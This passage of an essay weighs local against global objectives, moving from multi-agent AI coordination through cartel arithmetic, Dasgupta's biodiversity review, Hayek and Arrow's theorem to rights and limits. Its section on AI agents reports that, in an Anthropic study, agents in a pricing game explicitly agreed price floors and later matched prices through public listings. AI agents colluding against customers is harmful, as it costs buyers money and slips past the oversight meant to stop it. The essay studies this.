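AI developers mostly train and test a model by how it behaves on its own with one user. Several writers now argue that this isn't enough. Shen and colleagues write that "alignment does not compose by default". In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that the behaviour of a single model is important but "the wrong size for this world", in which agents from many owners deal with each other. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) also argues for attending to the environment that agents share.

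One can reply that most of the repairs consisted of telling individual agents to behave differently. The clinic's agents became excellent after three instructions, and Mythos 5 made peace far more often than older models without any new institution. Paliskara and colleagues themselves propose training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. The problem may just be a gap in how individual models have been trained so far.

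The example of nine agents and two servers shows that better training has a limit. If all nine have the same model and the same information and can't communicate, they all choose A with the same probability. The best probability is about 0.74, which yields 7.40 jobs on average. No amount of goodwill or intelligence can raise that average to 8. For that, something outside the agents has to make them choose differently from one another, such as a number, a message or a rule that depends on who they are.

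Much of the other evidence comes from Anthropic or researchers in its fellowship programme, and a large part of it concerns Claude models in simulations. The Tokyo group that ran the server experiments found related failures in models from three companies. None of these studies measures how often such failures occur among agents people use every day.

### Institutions for agents

Researchers have begun to test rules for groups of agents much as Ostrom and her colleagues tested them for groups of students. GovSim (2024), an early example, examines whether language-model agents can share a resource without exhausting it. CoopEval (2026) compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation when each agent would gain by defecting. Paliskara and colleagues note that both measure payoffs in a game, whereas their own tests measure what a user gets.

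Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) draws on the study of how people govern themselves to describe five ways in which agents that each act sensibly can fail as a group: overuse of a commons, a build-up of too many rules, failure to coordinate, free riding, and information cascades, in which agents copy earlier choices instead of using what they know. Anthropic has seen four of the five in its own systems, where agents work in teams of a few to several thousand. Its researchers recreated the failures under controlled conditions and tested rules, processes and incentives as remedies. They are optimistic that these remedies can fix some of the problems, "at least in the short run".

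Someone has to introduce remedies like these. Anthropic can impose a rule on agents it runs itself, and a company can appoint a lead for the agents in its codebase. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have no lead. When agents for sixteen strangers compete for the same holiday flat, the booking site could require them to read their messages before paying, but it may have little reason to, because it earns its commission whoever gets the flat.

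## Which whole should count, and who decides

Three shops buy the same product wholesale at 4 per unit, and the public buys 12 − p units when the price is p. If all three charge 8, they sell 4 units between them and make a total profit of 16, or 5.33 each. If one shop then cuts its price to 7.90, it takes the whole market, sells 4.1 units and makes a profit of 15.99. Its profit rises by 10.66, and its two rivals lose a combined 10.67.

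If the shops keep undercutting each other, the price falls to 4 and none of them makes a profit. They can avoid this by forming a *cartel*, an agreement among competitors to keep prices up. A cartel that sets the price at 8 earns the shops 16, the most they can make together, so it fully internalises the harm that price cuts do to rivals. But the customers' gain drops from 32 to 8, a loss of 24 that exceeds the shops' gain of 16. Price cuts hurt rivals only through prices, so once customers count too, most of that harm is a transfer to them and preventing it is wasteful.

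### AI agents that agree on prices

Anthropic put between three and eight AI agents into a pricing game of this kind. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

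Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since shops that compete until the price falls to 4 also end up with identical prices. The written agreement on price floors is stronger evidence. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, so we can't tell how much customers would have lost. Silent price-matching would be hard to prevent, because shops can do it using the same public listings that customers need.

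These agents cooperated readily, while the teams in the clinic and the merge queue often did not. Paliskara and colleagues propose training agents to consider one another's users. This would help patients in a full clinic, but it would strengthen a cartel if only the sellers had agents.

### A wider boundary can reverse the ranking

Suppose making each unit also causes pollution that costs the factory's neighbours 6. The table gives the total gain for three groupings of the people affected.

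| Who counts | Competition (8 units at 4) | Cartel (4 units at 8) |
|---|---|---|
| The shops | 0 | 16 |
| The shops and their customers | 32 | 24 |
| The shops, their customers and the neighbours | −16 | 0 |

The cartel is better than competition if only the shops count, worse if customers count too, and better again if the neighbours are also included. A regulator who considered only shops and customers would break up the cartel and lower the total for all three groups by 16. Accounting for one containing system can therefore harm the larger system around it. The highest total for all three groups is 2, reached by selling 2 units at 10. Competition would lead to this result if the factory paid a corrective charge of 6 and passed it on.

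The neighbours also belong to a region and a world economy, so this total can be questioned too, as Hitch noted of any higher criterion. An analyst can reasonably stop widening the boundary when including the next group is unlikely to change the decision, but has to look at that group to find out.

For most practical purposes, the outermost physical system is the biosphere, the part of the Earth where life exists, but that doesn't settle what should count. A factory's waste may kill fish in a river, but ecology can't determine whether their deaths matter in themselves or only because people eat the fish.

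### The economy inside the biosphere

The UK Treasury commissioned the review *The Economics of Biodiversity* from Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge. Dasgupta (2021) argues that economists have treated nature as something outside the economy, although the economy depends on it for food, clean water and a stable climate. He compares people's use of nature to a crowd on a hanging bridge, where each person tries to keep their balance and together they bring the bridge down.

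His central formula, the Impact Inequality, states that people demand more from nature than it can supply sustainably:

Ny/α > G(S).

N is the world's population and y is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, so Ny is world GDP. Dividing Ny by α, the efficiency with which people turn nature's goods and services into products, gives the demand on nature. S is the stock of natural assets, such as forests and fisheries, and G(S) is what that stock can supply each year without shrinking. By one estimate, which Dasgupta calls very crude, demand is about 1.6 times supply.

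At today's GDP, efficiency (α) would have to rise by 60 per cent to close the gap. If GDP doubled and nature's supply (G) stayed the same, efficiency would have to rise to 3.2 times its present level. Dasgupta argues that GDP can't grow without limit, because G has a limit and no technology can make α infinite.

The full review also says that GDP could "grow indefinitely" while tending to a finite limit. For example, an economy of 100 that grows by 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, would keep growing without ever reaching 200. But it couldn't keep growing by 3 per cent a year, which is what most people mean by continued growth.

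Dasgupta wants governments to judge development by *inclusive wealth*, the social value of produced capital (such as roads and machines), human capital (such as health and skills) and natural capital. GDP measures a year's output and doesn't subtract the loss of assets. A country that caught and sold all its fish in one year would report higher GDP that year, even though it would have none left to catch. Dasgupta still considers GDP indispensable for managing the economy in the short run.

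The review reports that between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person doubled, human capital per person rose by about 13 per cent and natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent. Whether total wealth rose depends on the prices used to add up the three kinds of capital. Suppose that in 1992 produced capital was worth 20 per person and human capital 50. Their growth then added 26.5. Total wealth rose if natural capital was worth 30, because its decline took away 12, but fell if natural capital was worth 90, because the decline took away 36.

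### Objections to pricing nature

In *The Dasgupta Review deconstructed* (2021), Clive Spash and Frédéric Hache reject this approach altogether. They argue that money creates only the illusion of a common measure, because no number of extra frogs makes up for fewer tigers. Economists often survey people about what they would pay to protect a species or landscape. Some respondents refuse to answer because they believe nature has rights or that such things aren't for sale. Spash and Hache object to treating these refusals as faulty data, pointing out that few people would name a price for time with a dying relative.

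They also argue that the methods suit only small changes, whereas mass extinction is a large one. Suppose a town has ten wells and needs seven. Losing one well does no harm, but losing all ten would leave the town without the seven it needs. Even a correct price for one more well, or one more hectare of forest, therefore can't be multiplied by the total number to value them all.

Dasgupta agrees with part of this criticism. He doesn't propose a single price for biomass, the total mass of living things, because a tonne in a rainforest has a different role from a tonne in a grassland. With one price for both, brokers could profit by buying biomass in an ecologically productive place and offsetting it in an unproductive one.

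The best defence of pricing is that leaving nature out of the accounts values its loss at zero. That is a good reason to include a rough price when the alternative is no protection, but a weaker one when a government can limit the damage directly. HM Treasury's summary of the review, *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), says there is often a strong economic case for restricting quantities instead of setting prices, because the consequences of degrading an ecosystem are so uncertain.

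### How far countries count nature

Governments have been slow to put a value on ecosystems, though many now measure them. The UN has a standard called the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting, and a UN expert committee (UNCEEA) surveys its use each year. The table is based on the committee's *Results of the 2025 Global Assessment of Environmental-Economic Accounting and Supporting Statistics* (2026).

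| Accounts compiled between 2021 and 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Any account under the standard | 98 |
| Energy accounts | 68 |
| At least one core ecosystem account | 49 |
| Ecosystem services, valued in money | 18 |
| Ecosystems as assets, valued in money | 10 |
| Species accounts | 4 |

The total of 98 countries is up from 54 in 2014, but a country needs only one account in five years to qualify. Of the wider group, 71 countries publish at least one account regularly. Measuring inclusive wealth requires asset values, which only ten countries compile for ecosystems. Spash and Hache note that the earlier study that reported the 40 per cent fall in natural capital covered minerals, fossil fuels, farmland, timber and fisheries, but not biodiversity.

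The rules for calculating GDP are also changing. In June 2025 the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted the *System of National Accounts 2025* without a vote. Under these rules, statistical offices should publish growth in net domestic product alongside GDP growth, according to the OECD's *Volume measures, time series, quarterly estimates and recording natural resources*. Net domestic product is GDP minus the depletion of natural resources and the wear on buildings and machines. Countries aim to apply the new rules fully by 2030.

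Even then, the accounts won't measure value to human welfare, which is what Dasgupta wants. OECD's *Measuring natural resources* explains that national accounts record exchange value, roughly what buyers would pay. If a forest protects a town from floods and nobody pays for the protection, exchange value can leave out most of what the forest is worth.

### Knowledge that no centre has

Some critics object to aiming at a global optimum at all, even with better accounts. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that economists had worked out the mathematical conditions for the best use of resources, but argued that no central planner could ever have all the facts needed to apply them.

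A planner may know how many lorries a region has and how much each carries, while a driver knows that one bridge floods after rain and that a certain customer is closed on Tuesdays. The driver's facts disappear when statisticians add up thousands of journeys, and some are out of date within hours. Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* quotes Hayek's conclusion that decisions that depend on such facts must rest with the "man on the spot". That person still needs to know how his choices affect the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices gave him this information.

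The best reply is that a centre can pursue a global objective without knowing everything. In the example with three users, one adjustable price led to the best allocation although the centre never learned how much each user valued the capacity. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against planning every action but much weaker against setting a corrective charge.

Market prices also leave out the harms that make a charge necessary. According to HM Treasury's summary, much of nature is free to use, and many effects on it are hard to trace because nature is often mobile, invisible or silent. Here the person on the spot can be the one who lacks information. A fisherman knows his own catch but may not notice that his boat reduces the catch of five other boats, while someone who collects figures from all six can see the effect.

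Dasgupta's review accepts that knowledge is dispersed and says that local communities often understand their ecosystems best. It recommends *polycentric* institutions, in which local, national and international bodies each make some of the decisions and share what they know.

### Rankings that don't add up

Kenneth Arrow's objection, from 1951, applies even if everybody's preferences are known. Suppose three residents rank three uses for a lake.

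| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Fishery | Reservoir | Nature reserve |
| Ben | Reservoir | Nature reserve | Fishery |
| Carla | Nature reserve | Fishery | Reservoir |

Two of the three prefer the fishery to the reservoir, two prefer the reservoir to the nature reserve, and two prefer the nature reserve to the fishery. Whichever plan the town picks, a majority would rather have another, so an optimiser cannot use majority opinion as its objective.

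Arrow proved that other voting rules can't avoid every such problem. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that a reasonable rule might be expected to meet:

- It works for any coherent set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's strict preferences always decide.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

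Except in the simplest cases, no rule meets all four conditions. For example, the town could give each resident's first choice 2 points and second choice 1. All three plans then score 3. If Ben moves the fishery above the nature reserve, the fishery scores 4 and beats the reservoir. This breaks the last condition, because nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

One way out is to give up the first condition. Suppose the residents are choosing a toll, and each person likes a toll less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed that majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that rankings like those of Ann, Ben and Carla don't fit this pattern, however the options are arranged in a line. Black's result therefore helps in choosing the size of a toll, but often not in choosing between different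 kinds of plan.

The more general reply is that the rules Arrow's theorem covers use only rankings. If we also know that the fishery is worth 9 to Ann and the other plans are worth at most 2 to anyone, we can add up the values and choose the fishery. The welfare totals for the factory and the laundry avoided Arrow's problem in the same way. But someone has to decide that one person's gain is comparable with another's loss, a step that Spash and Hache reject when economists apply it to nature. Global objectives are still possible under Arrow's theorem, but their designers can't avoid such judgements just by counting votes.

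The UN has run into this difficulty in its attempt to supplement GDP. At the request of member states, the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which proposed 31 indicators, from life expectancy to loneliness, in *Counting What Counts* (2026). The group reports that its members couldn't agree on a single headline number, or even a few. It calls equal weights for different dimensions transparent but essentially arbitrary. Hitch had made fun of analysts who treated all criteria as equal, which he called "misplaced democracy".

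One option the group considered was adjusting household income for inequality. Suppose country A has an income of 40 per person and a Gini index, a common measure of inequality, of 0.40, while country B has 36 and 0.30. If we multiply each income by one minus the Gini index, B is ahead by 25.2 to 24. If we use the same data but multiply by the square root of one minus the Gini index, which gives inequality less weight, A is ahead by 31.0 to 30.1.

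### One mistake everywhere

A global metric can also be wrong, and then everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. Suppose 100 districts each need a method for managing forests, and any method has a 10 per cent chance of failing badly. If the districts choose independently, 10 fail on average, and the chance that more than 20 fail is less than one in a thousand. If a ministry chooses one method for all of them, the average is still 10, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 fail. With separate methods, the districts that fail can also copy neighbours whose methods worked.

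The UN expert group notes, for example, that governments use GDP to allocate resources, international organisations use it to compare countries, and financial markets use it to judge economic prospects. Omitting the depletion of forests from one company's accounts misleads its owners, but omitting depletion from GDP can mislead all these users at once.

The weakness of this argument is its assumption that local mistakes are independent and stay local. Every boat owner on the lake has the same reason to ignore the other boats, so ten owners with separate objectives make the same mistake ten times. Carbon dioxide also does damage far beyond the district that emits it.

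Copies of one AI model can also fail together. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half chose to build one of two types of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate. In a separate Anthropic game, agents earned more by cooperating, but they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time. Separate objectives keep errors from spreading only if the decision-makers differ enough to make different mistakes.

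So the argument is a good reason to test a new metric in a few places first and to keep several others in use, but it does little to justify retaining objectives that already omit each part's effects on its neighbours.

### Limits, rights and the chance to object

People who distrust a global total can still restrict local objectives. Suppose a council is choosing between three plans for a power station on a river.

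| Plan | Value of electricity | Damage to the river | Loss to families who must move | Total | Fish that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dam | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Low dam | 70 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 60% |
| Turbines without a dam | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 80% |

A council that maximises the total builds the high dam. If it first requires that at least half the fish survive, it builds the low dam. If it also gives families the right to refuse to move, and they refuse, it installs the turbines.

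By the council's figures, the limit lowers the total by 10. But suppose the damage to the river is three times as large as the council thinks. The totals are then −30, 0 and 10, and the limit raises the total by 30. A council that thought both estimates equally likely would expect totals of 10, 20 and 20, so it would reject the high dam even without a limit. Limits are therefore most useful when the people who calculate the total don't know how wrong they may be, or when they have a reason to choose a low estimate of the damage.

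The UN expert group makes a similar argument for *planetary boundaries*, scientific estimates of how far people can alter the environment before the risk of irreparable damage becomes high. Without them, it warns, growth in other kinds of capital could hide the loss of nature. But a simple limit does not penalise damage that stays below the threshold. A plan that leaves 51 per cent of the fish passes the test, as does one that leaves 95 per cent, so a charge for damage within the limit is still useful.

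Limits also need enforcement. In 2022 countries agreed on 23 global biodiversity targets, including conserving 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030. At the halfway point, fewer than half of the national targets that countries had assessed were on track, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). Targets that need action outside environment ministries, such as those on finance and harmful subsidies, were among the furthest behind. An agriculture ministry that has to raise crop yields may have little reason to meet a biodiversity target.

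Rights protect people who would be sacrificed for a larger total. If a million customers each gain 0.0001 from the high dam's electricity, their gains total 100 and outweigh a loss of 10 to the families, even if no customer would notice the gain. The expert group says that violations such as torture and forced disappearances can't be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and recommends legal and institutional safeguards alongside its indicators. Unlike the right that Coase's confectioner might have sold to the doctor, these rights are meant to hold whatever anyone offers for them.

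A long list of absolute rights would be unworkable. Every new road creates a small risk of death, so a right never to face such a risk would forbid all roads. Rights can also conflict, as when one family's right to stay would leave another without safe drinking water. If every family can veto a dam, the last one to agree can hold out for most of the gain. Absolute rights are easiest to defend when they protect identifiable people from severe harm, while governments can weigh small risks spread over many people against the benefits.

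Governments can also let the people affected challenge the objective itself. Britain tracks 59 indicators of well-being and changed them after the COVID-19 pandemic to focus more on inequality, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care work (United Nations, 2026). A fixed formula would have kept leaving these out.

The UN's measures of progress are now open to this kind of challenge. The UN's call for contributions in July 2026 drew more than 160 submissions, and opinion remains divided over whether to use no headline number, a few, or a single index. Talks resumed in November and are meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

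Consultation favours those with the most at stake individually. In the cartel example, three shops would gain 5.33 each, while a thousand customers would lose only 0.024 each, so the shops are more likely to attend a hearing. People may also object to a measure because it would embarrass them. During the expert group's consultations, many participants warned against politically sensitive indicators, but avoiding these could exclude some of the most important ones.

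People in other countries may have no say in a country's objectives. The expert group's indicators mainly cover what happens inside each country, and the group says no comprehensive measures of effects abroad exist yet. A country that closes its steelworks and imports steel could therefore report cleaner air while the smoke moves to the country that makes the steel. The group recommends developing indicators of such effects, which would give people near the foreign steelworks evidence of the harm but no vote on the importing country's objectives.
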